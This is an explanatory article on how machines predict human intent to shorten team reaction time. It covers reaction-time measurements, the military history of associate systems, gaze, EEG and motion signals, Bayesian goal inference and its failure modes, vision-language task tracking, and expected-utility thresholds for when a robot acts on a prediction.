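# Predicting human intent to reduce reaction time in human-machine teaming

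## What intent prediction is and which delays it can shorten

Intent prediction is a machine's inference of what the person working with it is about to do. Engineers build it into robots, vehicles, aircraft cockpits, artificial limbs and ordinary software so that the machine can prepare or start its share of a task before anyone gives an order. Its main appeal is that it can save time. People need a moment to notice something, decide what to do, and move or speak, and a machine that waits for them to finish adds its own delay.

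A robot that fetches things for someone normally starts only after the person says what they want. *Rebellion and Obedience* (2019), a paper on handheld robots, describes earlier work in which a statistical classifier predicted requests an average of about 1.8 seconds before the person spoke them, with roughly 76% accuracy. Two roboticists, Huang and Mutlu, then built a robot that acted on these predictions, and the collaboration was more efficient than when the robot followed only spoken commands.

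Reactive assistance starts only after the operator, the person working with the machine, explicitly requests help. In anticipatory assistance, the machine prepares or starts the help before the request. The same robot can do either. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) had 18 people build a seven-layer coloured tower from memory. A mobile robot helped only on request in one condition, and delivered bricks and signalled errors on its own initiative in another.

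### Teams, intents and commands

Human-machine teaming means people and machines working toward a common goal and adjusting to each other. *Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop* (Laird, Ranganath and Gershman, 2019) reports on a meeting of 21 researchers that the US Defense Department sponsored. It distinguishes tools, which take up the user's undivided attention, from teammates, which adapt to the person's state and anticipate the person's intentions. In one of its examples, a user asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to play a good song. Siri processes the words correctly but misses the intent, so it searches the music library for a track called "A Good Song" and reports that there isn't one.

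*Anticipatory Human-Machine Interaction* (Borst, Bulling and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same point with the example of a person carrying a table with a robot that can only react. When the person needs to put the table down for a moment or change grip at a corner, the robot will detect this only after it happens.

In everyday speech, the words "goal", "action", "command" and "intent" overlap. A goal is the outcome a person wants, such as a finished gearbox. An action is a single step toward that goal, such as picking up a screw. A command is a signal the person deliberately sends to the machine, such as a word, a tap or a push on a stick. Intent is the goal or next action the person has chosen or is choosing. No sensor measures intent directly, so the machine must infer it.

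Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, write a person's action as a = π(s, g), where s is the state of the surroundings, g is the person's goal, and π is the policy, meaning how that person goes about things. On an assembly line, the robot may already know g because the product never changes, and then it only has to infer how this particular worker likes to proceed. In a home, it usually knows neither g nor π. A claim that a machine "predicts intent" can refer to either situation, but predicting the next screw in a known assembly is far easier than predicting that somebody wants the kitchen tidied.

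Patel and Chernova also offer a way to measure whether the robot's help was worthwhile, by comparing what happened with the robot there to what would have happened without it. If ΔV is the change in the value of the goals achieved and ΔC is the change in the total cost of the work, the robot's presence is worth ΔV − ΔC. A wrong action raises ΔC because the person has to undo or redo something, so a robot can be very quick and still leave its operator worse off.

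Aviation research has long distinguished commands from intent. In the late 1980s, McCoy and Boys's *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems* derived a fighter pilot's intent from three sources: simple commands, complex commands that the computer had to break into steps, and inference from the pilot's behaviour in context. For example, opening the "Systems" menu is a command, but if there have been signs of engine trouble, the pilot probably intends to see the detailed engine page.

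### From event to joint action

Suppose a light at a workbench signals that the worker needs a part only the robot can reach. The worker perceives the light, decides what to do, activates muscles and gives a command. The robot then plans and moves. Reaction time runs from the light coming on to the start of the worker's response, and includes perception, decision and muscle activation. Machine response time runs from the command to the start of the robot's action. Team response time runs from the light coming on to the effective joint action, whoever performs it.

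The usual round figure for a simple response to a visual signal is 250 milliseconds. *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* (Zabalza, Fei et al., 2019) cites it along with 170 ms for a sound and 150 ms for a touch. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma et al., 2015) reports a slightly lower mean from careful measurement, 231 ms among 1,469 people in New Zealand who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Correcting for delays in the screen and the mouse lowered the mean to 213 ms. A separate finger-tapping test measured how long each person took to start a movement, and subtracting that time left about 131 ms for detecting the stimulus. Producing the finger press took the remaining 100 ms or so.

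Other large studies that Woods and colleagues collected report reaction times from 233 ms to nearly 400 ms. They suspect that equipment explains part of this variation, since computer hardware and software can add up to 100 ms to a measurement. Researchers who report a 50 ms reduction in reaction time should therefore show that it did not come from better equipment.

These tests involve hardly any decision, because there is one signal and one response. When people must first recognise the signal, the average reaction time rises from 220 to 384 ms, according to figures from a 1968 book reproduced in *Reaction time*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements. Choosing among several responses takes longer still. In an experiment with 47 people, *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* found that conflicting information added about 33 ms, all of it before the responding muscle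 became active.

Researchers can locate that moment with electromyography (EMG), in which electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical signal muscles give off when they activate. *Speeding-up while growing-up*, a study of children and adolescents, uses the onset of this signal to split each reaction into premotor time, from stimulus to muscle activity, and motor time, from muscle activity to response. The limb starts to move a little after the muscle activates. *Utilization of Classification Learning Algorithms for Upper-Body Non-Cyclic Motion Prediction* puts this electromechanical delay at 50 to 200 ms, depending on the speed of the intended movement, the mass of the body part and the individual. For a button press, the 250 ms already includes this delay, so adding it would count it twice.

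Giving the command can take longer than all of these delays. In *GEAR* (2025), a study of robot-assisted assembly, people using the touch-screen version had to tap a picture of each part before the robot would retrieve it. A spoken request also takes time. The 1.8-second lead in the work behind Huang and Mutlu's robot, about seven times as long as a simple visual reaction, suggests how much time prediction could save.

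Zabalza and colleagues measured the machine's part of the delay on a large KUKA industrial arm that had to steer around a moving obstacle (a remote-controlled car). Capturing an image took 45 ms, processing it 14 ms, replanning the path 57 ms and the arm's own latency 30 ms, for a total of 146 ms. Because the modules ran in parallel, the system refreshed its output every 57 ms, but the arm still took 146 ms to react to an event. An arm triggered by a button would skip image capture and processing and, on the same figures, start in about 87 ms.

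None of these delays includes the machine's movement. Zabalza and colleagues stopped timing when the arm had moved a hundredth of a millimetre. For a robot that must fetch a part from across a workshop, the journey is likely to be the longest delay.

### Three meanings of a faster reaction

"Reducing reaction time" can mean that the machine responds faster, the person moves faster, or the machine acts in the person's place. Each affects a different part of the interval.

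| Part of the interval | Typical time | Faster machine response | Faster human movement | Machine acts in the person's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | about 130 ms | same | same | drops out |
| Decision | very little for one signal and one response; 160 ms or more if the person must recognise the signal | same | same | drops out |
| Muscle activation | 50–200 ms | same | shorter | drops out |
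| Command | from a button press to a second or more | same, but the machine can work during it | shorter if the command is a movement | drops out |
| Machine planning | about 60 ms for the KUKA arm | partly or wholly done in advance | same | same, plus the machine's own sensing |
| Machine movement | depends on the distance | can start early | same | same |

How much a prediction speeds up the machine's response depends on its lead time, which is how long before the operator's action or command the prediction is available. If the machine needs a time M to get ready and a correct prediction comes L ahead of the command, the operator waits M − L after giving the command, or not at all if L is longer than M. *Rebellion and Obedience* mentions a motion-tracking system that predicted the target of a reach about half a second before the hand touched it. Half a second is enough to remove the wait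 for the 87 ms start of an industrial arm, but it would shorten a five-second fetch by only a tenth. Neither saving changes the operator's own reaction time.

Speeding up the person means intervening in the body, for example by stimulating a muscle electrically. Of these approaches, only this one reduces reaction time in the psychologist's sense. If the device waits for the muscle's own electrical signal, it can save at most the 50 to 200 ms between that signal and the limb's movement. A stimulator that fires earlier, before the operator has decided anything, could save more time, but it would then be hard to tell whether the reaction was the operator's or the device's.

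When the machine acts in the person's place, the human part of the interval disappears. Team response time can then fall to something like the 146 ms of the KUKA arm plus the movement itself, even though the operator is no faster. Intent prediction is easiest to confuse with ordinary automation in this case. Zabalza and colleagues' arm avoids obstacles without needing a model of what anyone wants, so its speed is evidence of sensing and planning, not of how well a machine can infer intent. A machine uses intent prediction when it acts toward a goal that it attributes to this particular operator. Often it takes over only part of the action, through shared autonomy, which combines the operator's commands with the machine's own actions toward the inferred goal.

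### Automation bias and sense of agency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. A writer makes an error of commission by accepting a spell-checker's wrong correction, and an error of omission by overlooking a misspelling because the checker did not flag it. Those cues concern the text, whereas an intent prediction concerns the operator's own intent, which the operator ought to know best. Even so, an operator who is still deciding on a next step may take a tool because the robot is already holding it out. The prediction then turns out to be correct because the robot's offer influenced the choice.

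Sense of agency is a person's feeling of having caused and controlled an action. Anticipatory assistance can weaken it, because the action may begin before the person has commanded it. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, warn that heavy reliance on inferred intent leads to operators feeling, and perhaps being, "out of control", and that highly trained people in dangerous situations will resist it. This is opinion, though Miller had by then worked on such systems for 17 years. Operators can also feel more or less in control than they are. They may feel fully in charge while following a wrong cue, or feel they have no control while the machine does exactly what they want.

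### Early history

Intent prediction has mostly military roots. Defense One's *The Army Wants AI to Read Soldiers' Minds* traces it to the Second World War, when German bombers had become too fast for gunners who aimed with range tables and hand calculations. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that gun and gunner had to merge through instruments, with the person interpreting the machine, the machine interpreting the person, or both.

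The first large attempt to infer an operator's intent was the Pilot's Associate, which the US Air Force and DARPA began in the mid-1980s with parallel contracts of about $40 million each to Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. They wanted cooperating programs that would track the mission, the aircraft and the pilot of a single-seat fighter, and adapt displays and automation to what the pilot was trying to do. Miller and Dorneich recount that the programs worked by logical deduction from the mission plan and the aircraft's functions. McCoy and Boys describe this reasoning as the reverse of a human performance model, which normally predicts behaviour from a known purpose, because the computer had to infer the purpose from the behaviour.

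By 1991 both contractors had demonstrated full missions in simulation. The Army followed with a helicopter version, which cost nearly $80 million and ended in 1999 with live flights in a modified Apache. Pilots could, in effect, tell the system that they did not intend to attack and that it should stop trying to help them do so. Miller and Dorneich count Microsoft's Office Assistant, "Clippy", as the largest associate system yet deployed, although its developers had little or no contact with the military work.

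Augmented cognition came next and shifted measurement to the user's mental load. According to Aviation Today (2005), the DARPA programme spanned fiscal years 2002 to 2006 and had $59 million in funding. Sensors on the head and body fed "gauges" of mental load, and when a gauge showed overload, the interface held back minor messages, cleared clutter from a map or switched from text to speech. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006), the official report, states that one team correctly classified changes in attention more than 98% of the time, in under 300 ms. This result concerns cognitive state, and a system that detects a soldier's overload may still be unable to predict which message the soldier would have opened next.

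In 2019 scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed combining the two strands by feeding AI systems information about a soldier's intent, drawn from brain activity. Defense One's *ARL wants anticipatory AI to adapt to soldiers' needs* reports that the researchers used MRI scans of 30 people to build computer models of how nine brain systems connect. They then simulated stimulation of particular regions and measured how brain activity synchronized. The study did not test whether a machine could predict what someone was about to do. Neuroscientist Jean Vettel told Defense One that the work aimed at understanding intent seconds to minutes before an action, a far longer lead than Huang and Mutlu's robot had. However, MRI scanners are confined to the laboratory, and Vettel's description of how soldiers might use the method assumed vastly better brain recording than was then available.

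## Reading the signals and inferring the goal

To predict intent, a machine needs a signal from the operator and a method for inferring the goal from that signal. The signal limits the lead time, because no method can infer a goal from data that don't yet contain information about it. The choice of signal also determines what the operator has to wear, do or put up with.

### Five signals

People usually look at an object before they handle it. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), a study of assistive robots, distinguishes implicit from explicit use of gaze. A system uses gaze implicitly when it tracks the glances people make anyway, and explicitly when the user stares at an object to select it. A deliberate stare is already a command, so only implicit gaze can indicate the user's goal before the user gives one.

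Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, recorded implicit gaze from people steering a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker. Gaze led the gripper by a median of 1,667 ms when it closed on an object and 933 ms when it opened to release one. Part of that lead probably arises because a remote-controlled arm is slow, so gaze would lead a bare hand by less.

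The team wanted the recordings to train robots rather than to assist operators, but one of their tests bears on prediction. A robot had to catch a rolling ball, with a crosshair drawn on its camera image as a hint. When the crosshair marked where a small network trained on the recordings estimated a person would look, the robot succeeded in 52% of 50 attempts. With the crosshair on the ball itself, it succeeded in 12%, no better than the 14% with no crosshair. People evidently look where the ball will be. When the crosshair marked the ball's calculated position 541 ms ahead, the robot succeeded in 38% of attempts, and with so few attempts the gap between 38% and 52% could be chance.

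Huang and Mutlu's smoothie-serving robot also relied on gaze. The main weakness of gaze is that the system assigns it to the wrong object when two objects are close together and the eye tracker is imprecise. With an ordinary camera, the operator doesn't need a headset, but gaze estimates have additional errors, which *SLYKLatent* (2024), a paper on estimating gaze from images of the face, attributes partly to changes in lighting and facial expression. People also look at many things they don't intend to touch.

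Reaching motion is harder to misread, but it gives less warning. In *Coordinating human-robot collaboration by EEG-based human intention prediction and vigilance control*, Lyu, Maýe and colleagues (2022) point out that reaches toward targets that are close together look much the same at first. A reliable prediction then has to wait until the hand has covered much of the distance.

Some designers combine gaze and hand motion. *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots* (2025) describes a system by Belcamino that computes an attention score for the operator as α × gaze + β × hand motion, with the weights α and β learned from labelled examples. This helps when one signal is weak. But if the operator glances at one object while reaching for another, fixed weights will give priority to the same signal every time, whether or not it indicates the right object.

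An operator steering a robot with a joystick already produces a stream of signals, which can be read without extra equipment. The quality of these signals varies widely. *Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that people with disabilities often depend on chin joysticks or neural implants, which control only a few directions of movement at once and produce noisy commands.

Brain activity should give the earliest warning because it precedes movement. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, shows a deflection called the readiness potential about 500 ms before a person moves. Researchers have used this potential to predict which arm will move, and similar signals precede a driver's braking. Identifying which of several objects a person intends to select requires a different technique.

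Lyu and colleagues projected a white disc onto a table, flickering 15 times a second. The brain's response to the flicker spreads across the scalp differently depending on where the disc falls in the person's field of vision, so a cap with 32 electrodes can be used to identify which of five blocks the person is looking at. This is therefore another way to measure gaze, using signals from the back of the head. Among 17 people the median accuracy was 88%, compared with 20% for guessing, but for some it was as low as 50%. The participants also had to stare at the target for two seconds before reaching for it, which is why the machine could identify the target before the hand moved.

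The benefit to the team was modest. A robot that used these predictions touched 95.0% as many targets as it did with nobody in its way, compared with 92.8% when it relied on tracking the person's arm. In a third condition, the robot also adjusted its speed to the person's alertness and reached 110%, but its speed limit was generally higher in that condition, so the result can't be attributed to intent prediction.

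The remaining signal is the operator's progress through the task, which doesn't come from the body. A machine given the procedure and the steps already finished can predict the next step before the operator looks or moves. This requires someone to write the procedure down first and the operator to follow it reasonably closely.

| Signal | Lead time | Typical errors | What the operator wears or accepts |
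|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 0.9 to 1.7 s before a remote-controlled gripper acts | wrong object when objects are close together; idle glances | eye tracker or headset, or a camera pointed at the face |
| Reaching motion | about half a second before the hand arrives, less among crowded targets | reaches that start alike; a hand that is only passing by | cameras with a clear view of the hand |
| Control inputs | depends on the machine; most of a minute in slow joystick work | noise, hesitation, detours | nothing new |
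| Brain activity | about 0.5 s before movement; with the flickering disc, before the reach but after 2 s of staring | large differences between people | electrode cap, calibration session, flickering light |
| Position in a known task | one step or more | steps done in another order; one misread step that spoils the next | a written procedure, and usually a camera |

### Bayesian goal inference

None of these signals identifies a goal by itself. A hand moving left could be on its way to anything on the left. Recursive Bayesian inference handles this by giving every possible goal a probability and revising all of them after each movement:

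P_t(g) ∝ P(a_t | s_t, g) P_{t−1}(g)

Here g is a possible goal, a_t is what the operator does at time t, and s_t is the situation at that moment, such as where the hand and the objects are. P_{t−1}(g) is the probability the goal had before the movement. The likelihood, P(a_t | s_t, g), is how probable the movement would be if g were the goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the machine multiplies these two numbers for every goal, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. The method is recursive because the machine uses the resulting probabilities as the starting point for the next movement.

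A common way to choose the likelihood is to assume that people move fairly efficiently. The likelihood of a movement given a goal then falls exponentially, in proportion to exp(−w), where w is the distance, time or effort the movement wastes compared with the best movement toward that goal.

Suppose a screwdriver, a wrench and a hammer lie on a bench, and the operator is at first equally likely to reach for any of them. The operator then makes two identical movements. Each leads straight to the screwdriver, but is 1 unit out of the way for the wrench and 2 units out of the way for the hammer.

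| | Screwdriver | Wrench | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each movement | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Likelihood, exp(−cost) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Probability at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one movement | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| After two movements | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The three likelihoods add up to 1.50, so the screwdriver's probability is 1 divided by 1.50, or 0.67. For the second movement, multiplying each probability by its likelihood again and dividing by the new sum raises the screwdriver's probability to 0.87.

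Real systems often measure cost indirectly. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to grasp each of several objects on a desk, and compared the operator's commands with what the arm would have done for each object. The closer the match, the more likely that object is the goal. One comparison uses the last six commands, which makes predictions steady but slow to follow a new goal. Another uses only the current direction, so it responds quickly to a new goal but also to a trembling hand. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two.

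### Hierarchical Intention Tracking

The basic formula gives old movements as much weight as new ones. Suppose the operator makes ten movements toward the screwdriver and then turns to the hammer, so that each new movement has a cost of 0 for the hammer and 2 for the screwdriver. The two tools become equally probable only after ten movements toward the hammer. The usual remedy is to assume, before each update, a small chance that the operator has switched goals. If that chance is 1% per movement, split between the other two tools, the hammer becomes the most probable goal after three movements, with a probability of about 0.69.

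Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025; not the Huang who worked with Mutlu) build on this idea in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*. Their system updates its probabilities 30 times a second and sets the chance that the person's intent is unchanged since the last update at 99%, which gives about a 26% chance of a switch within any one second.

In the task, a person fits together four two-part electrical connectors in any order, and a robot arm pushes each one tight. Two cameras track the person's right wrist. For each possible destination, the system predicts where the wrist would go next if it were heading there at its current speed. It then raises the probability of the destinations whose predictions closely match the wrist's actual position.

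The "hierarchical" part is a second level of intent, which is whether the person is working independently or reaching for the robot to guide it by hand after a failed push. Evidence about the wrist updates the probability that the person wants to cooperate, and that probability then weights the destinations at the level below. If cooperation looks likely, the arm moves to meet the hand. Because the hand may only be passing the gripper on its way elsewhere, the robot then uses a second tree of intents to check whether the hand keeps approaching. If the hand turns away toward one of the connectors, the arm goes back to work.

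Ten people tried this system and three simpler ones, six times each. Compared with guiding the arm by hand throughout, the full system reduced the energy people used per trial from 31.8 joules to 8.9, but increased the average time from 64 seconds to 167. A version in which the arm worked alone, with no way to recover from errors, took 103 seconds but left an average of 1.84 of the four connectors badly joined. An arm that moves by itself beside a person has to go slowly and keep its distance, and in this task knowing the person's intent didn't save enough time to make up for that.

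The two systems that could detect a wish to cooperate often gave false alarms. In 54 of their 116 trials, they detected this wish at least once when it was absent or the person had abandoned it. Among those trials, the version with the second check took 178 seconds and the version without it took 202. In one trial for which Huang and colleagues give frame-by-frame figures, the system identified the right destination 90.0% of the time and the right mode of working 87.8%.

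The prediction also comes rather late. The system registers a connector only after its probability has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds, and by then the person is already working on it. This saves the operator a command, but it doesn't let the robot start much earlier.

### Finding the candidates in the scene

Huang and colleagues' robot starts with a list of every place the hand might go. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that makes its own list using a colour-and-depth camera mounted on a robot arm. The method divides the image into objects, discards anything more than a metre away or nearly flush with the table, and keeps the regions that the gripper could grasp. Each region gets a starting probability that depends partly on how much it stands out visually. As the operator steers the arm with a joystick, the method raises the probability of regions that fit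 the arm's approach and lowers that of the others.

One operator carried out 20 grasping steps while watching only video feeds. The objects were tea bags and a water container, two similar packs of medicine, and assorted belongings on a table. The team then replayed the recordings through GUIDER at their original speed. The true target was among the candidates all 20 times, but a long enough list would guarantee that, so the timing is more informative. On average, GUIDER settled on the right target after 3.7 seconds, which was 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. The prediction was correct for 96.4% of that interval.

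The 50-second lead is much longer than the half second that a reaching hand gives, mostly because it is hard to grasp things by joystick through a camera. The operator needed between 23 and 96 seconds to make a first attempt. Timing also began only after the operator had held the arm still for ten seconds, so it excluded the 4.9 seconds that GUIDER takes, on average, to build its list. Revising the probabilities afterwards takes about a seventh of a millisecond, so nearly all the computing time is spent on perception.

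In 17 of the 20 steps, GUIDER identified the target after the arm had moved closer, and Kenny and colleagues argue from this that its predictions were not guesses based on the initial scene. In the other three, the correct target ranked first from the start. One of these involved a tea bag among similar tea bags, and the prediction was correct for only 67.4% of the remaining time, the lowest figure in the study.

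### Plan recognition

A machine can't use movement to predict a step that the operator hasn't begun. Plan recognition can predict further ahead because it uses a stored breakdown of the task into goals, subgoals and actions to find the goal that best explains the actions so far. If someone has filled a kettle and taken out a cup, "make tea" and "make coffee" explain those actions equally well. Both require boiling water, so the machine could safely switch the kettle on but not yet fetch a tea bag.

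The military associate systems that began with the Pilot's Associate work this way. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, a US Air Force dissertation, describes these systems as graphs that link goals to the methods for achieving them, with probabilities attached. The dissertation also lists their limits. Operators can't see into the graph, so it is hard for them to correct the system when its inference is wrong. Changes to the aircraft or to how crews operate can require new testing. The designers also assume that operators want to reach their goals by the methods in the graph.

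Schneider's own work addresses this last point. Two pilots may agree on what to do but disagree on how to do it, for instance whether speed matters more than staying out of sight. In a simulation of remotely piloted aircraft, operators repeatedly ranked such priorities as the situation changed, and an existing ranking algorithm estimated their rankings from the data. Schneider cautiously calls the accuracy "heuristically acceptable", though few others have tried to predict this aspect of intent.

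### Trained sequence models

Someone who knows the task has to supply the task graph and the cost function, unless a trained model can learn them from recordings. The simplest models of this kind classify a fixed window of recent movement, such as the last second of a reach. Huang and colleagues object that this ignores whatever happened before the window.

Song and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains a memory of what came before. Their method, for steering a mobile robot or a cursor around obstacles, combines the network with Bayes' rule:

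p(i | u, c) ∝ p(u | i) p(i | c)

The intent i is the user's next intended action, u is the current command and c is the context. The trained network supplies p(i | c), a prediction of what this kind of user tends to do in this kind of place. This prediction can give probability to several options at once, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The other factor, p(u | i), describes how noisy the controls are. The command mostly determines the estimate when the user has a clean joystick, but learned habits have more influence when the user has an unreliable neural implant. In tests with people at keyboards and monkeys with implants, the method estimated intent more accurately than earlier methods.

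A network trained to imitate needs recordings, and it will also pick up coincidences in them. If every driver in the data happened to slow down near a red door, the network may learn that doors cause braking. Song and colleagues try to counter this by training the network in a simulated environment that rewards it for reaching the goal.

### Vision-language models with task context

A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, already has broad knowledge of everyday activities and needs no training on the particular task. *Modular Framework for Responsive and Explainable Robotic Assistance* (Asad, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA, a system built around such a model. AURA also keeps a human-centric digital twin, a virtual copy of the workspace and the person in it.

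AURA gives a model the most recent video frames, a graph of the task's steps and the model's own previous answer. The model marks each step as completed, in progress or pending, and names the likely next action. In the first test, it had to follow a video of one person making tea in their own order. Asad and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and falsely reported items. A small open model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.10 because it answered "Unknown" for most frames and invented actions for others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.67, or 0.64 without its previous answer.

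The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was only slightly more accurate than Flash Lite under the same conditions, and it took 17.1 seconds per answer instead of 3.5. This delay reduces the lead time. A prediction that takes 17 seconds to compute is useful only for events more than 17 seconds away, so it could help with the next stage of a recipe but not with a movement as quick as a reach.

Vision-language models also lose track of things they can't see. In one recording, a cup sat behind a closed microwave door for 66 frames, and the best model tested located it correctly in 26% of them. AURA therefore has a separate tracker that follows objects and stores their last known location. On a video of someone laminating fibreglass with resin, adding the tracker raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.86, mainly because the model stopped confusing two bottles.

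Tracking the person accurately did not guarantee useful help. In another tea-making test, the robot should have intervened six times, for example by bringing the water bottle or switching on the kettle. Flash Lite triggered two to three times that many interventions. It scored 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards the right action at the right time and penalises acting when the robot should wait. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash tracked the person about as accurately but scored 0.62, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.74. These scores will date quickly, since the newer light model did so much better than the older one.

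Asad and colleagues also mention a kitchen robot, LIT, that uses a language model inside a Bayesian filter, so the two approaches can be combined. Language models can also predict what computer users need from what is on their screens.

### How inference fails

The most deceptive failure occurs when the operator's goal is missing from the machine's list. Suppose the operator at the bench wants a pair of pliers that isn't on the list, and each movement toward them is 3, 4 and 5 units out of the way for the screwdriver, wrench and hammer. Only the differences between these numbers affect the result, so the probabilities are the same as before: 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 after the first movement, then 0.87 after the second for the screwdriver, which the operator doesn't want. To an observer, the operator seems to keep resisting the robot's help.

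The division discards the evidence that none of the goals fits. Before the division, the likelihoods add up to 0.07 in this case, compared with 1.50 when the operator was heading for the screwdriver. A machine that monitors this total can detect that none of its goals fits. Kenny and colleagues describe a system by Zurek and others that does something similar and returns control to the user when no known intent explains the user's behaviour. Huang and colleagues name their fixed list as a limitation. GUIDER does better, but it too freezes its list at the start of each prediction, so the list won't include an object that someone puts on the table a moment later.

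When a user changes their mind, the robot keeps helping with the old goal for a while. Assuming a higher chance of switching shortens this lag, but then a few stray movements can overturn a correct prediction. Song and colleagues regard this as a dilemma. A command that suddenly points toward another goal may reflect a new intent or a slip of the hand, and a single command isn't enough to tell which. Some systems return control to the user whenever the disagreement between user and robot passes a threshold, but a large slip can trigger this as easily as a real change of goal.

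Chen and colleagues tested this with 12 people who steered a robot arm toward objects on a desk. Depending on the trial, participants kept to one goal, switched goals, or went back and forth. Compared with no assistance, ordinary shared autonomy did not significantly improve agreement between the robot's commands and the person's, and it reduced agreement when people went back and forth. Agreement improved when the arm also resisted movements away from its inferred goal, which let people feel which goal it had inferred. However, participants switched goals when they heard a sound, and people who are truly undecided may behave less neatly.

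Using exp(−cost) assumes that operators move efficiently. This assumption fails when they swing wide around a cup, overshoot, or get tired. The predicted goal then switches back and forth, or becomes whatever lies along the detour, even though the operator's goal hasn't changed. Designers can compensate by multiplying the cost by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.2, the first movement in the bench example raises the screwdriver's probability only to 0.40, and the second to 0.47. The machine then makes fewer premature predictions with a clumsy operator but is needlessly slow with a skilled one. No fixed factor suits an operator for long, because the same person may be skilled in the morning and clumsy by evening.

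Poor calibration is harder to spot because it doesn't appear in any single prediction. If a machine is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out right. Checking this requires collecting many predictions, grouping them by stated confidence and counting how many were right. Accuracy figures like GUIDER's 96.4% don't measure calibration. In their chart of the 20 steps, Kenny and colleagues divide each probability by the largest one at that moment, which shows the ranking but not whether the probabilities are well calibrated. Chen and colleagues define confidence as the difference in probability between the two most likely goals, which is about 0.75 after two movements in the bench example. This is useful for adjusting how much the robot helps, but it doesn't mean the prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

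Bayesian systems tend to be overconfident because the formula treats each movement as new evidence. Two video frames a thirtieth of a second apart show practically the same movement, so the machine counts it twice. Huang and colleagues had a related problem. When they predicted each wrist position from the one just measured, the errors were unrealistically small and the probabilities swung too sharply. They loosened the calculation until the tracking was stable, which made the system usable but did not guarantee that its probabilities were calibrated.

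Finally, accuracy can be lower in live use than on recorded data. AURA's tea-making test shows one reason. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.83 when it had the true history as context, but 0.67 when it had its own previous answers instead. Once the model had mislabelled an early step, it tended to stay on the wrong branch of the task. A live system never has the true history, so 0.67 is the realistic figure.

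Timing also suffers. Kenny and colleagues measure how long GUIDER took to reach a lasting correct prediction, but only someone who already knows the target can identify that moment. A live system has to commit to a prediction without knowing the target. It also may not get a ten-second pause, in which case the 4.9 seconds of image processing would be added to the 3.7 seconds.

Live assistance also changes the behaviour the machine is trying to predict. Huang and colleagues assume in their model that people choose their goals regardless of what the robot does. This was true by design in GUIDER's recordings, because the robot gave no help. An operator who feels the arm start to move toward the wrong object will push back, and a system trained only on unassisted people has no examples of that response. Accuracy can still remain fairly stable over time. When a robot acted on Lyu and colleagues'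 brain-signal predictions as they came in, their median accuracy was 88% in the first session and 86% in the third.

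## Deciding when to act on a prediction, and how far

In the bench example, the robot puts the chance that its operator wants the screwdriver at 67% after one movement and 87% after two. Whether it should fetch the screwdriver also depends on how much time the operator gains if the prediction is right and loses if it is wrong, and on how much the robot does before it gets a command.

### Degrees of commitment

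A machine can act on a prediction without carrying out the whole action. The table lists five degrees of commitment, from weakest to strongest.

| Degree of commitment | At the bench | What the operator loses if the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare silently | The robot plans a path to the screwdriver | Almost nothing |
| Begin a reversible movement | The arm moves toward the screwdriver but doesn't pick it up | The time the arm needs to stop and change direction |
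| Suggest | A light shines on the screwdriver, or a voice offers to fetch it | A moment's attention |
| Act unless vetoed | The robot announces that it will fetch the screwdriver, and does so unless the operator objects | The effort of objecting, or the full cost of the action if the operator misses the announcement |
| Act outright | The robot picks up the screwdriver and hands it over | The time to put it back, plus any damage |

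The order is only approximate. A suggestion involves no physical movement, but it interrupts the operator, and an operator who is concentrating may prefer an arm that starts to move without asking. Suggestions also save less time, because the operator still has to answer. A machine can move up the scale as its confidence grows, for example by planning a path at one probability and starting to move at a higher one.

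### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, b the time a right prediction saves, and c the time a wrong one costs, both compared with waiting for a command. Acting on the prediction then saves, on average,

pb − (1 − p)c

This is zero at the break-even probability:

p* = c / (b + c)

The machine should act when p is above p*, where acting saves time on average, and wait when p is below it. If a wrong prediction loses as much time as a right one saves, p* is 50%. If it loses only a ninth as much, p* is 10%, and the machine should act even on some predictions that are probably wrong. This assumes that p is well calibrated. An overconfident machine will act too early, and the formula won't show the error.

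In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this kind of reasoning to software that sometimes acts on its own initiative. Mutlu, in lecture slides from 2026, calls it the foundational framework for proactive systems. It rests on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The user either has a certain goal (G) or doesn't (¬G), and the system either acts (A) or doesn't (¬A), which makes four outcomes, each with a utility u. The benefit and the cost are then

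b = u(A, G) − u(¬A, G)

c = u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G)

Setting the expected utility of acting equal to that of waiting gives the same p*. The version in seconds is a special case, since utilities can also include annoyance or danger.

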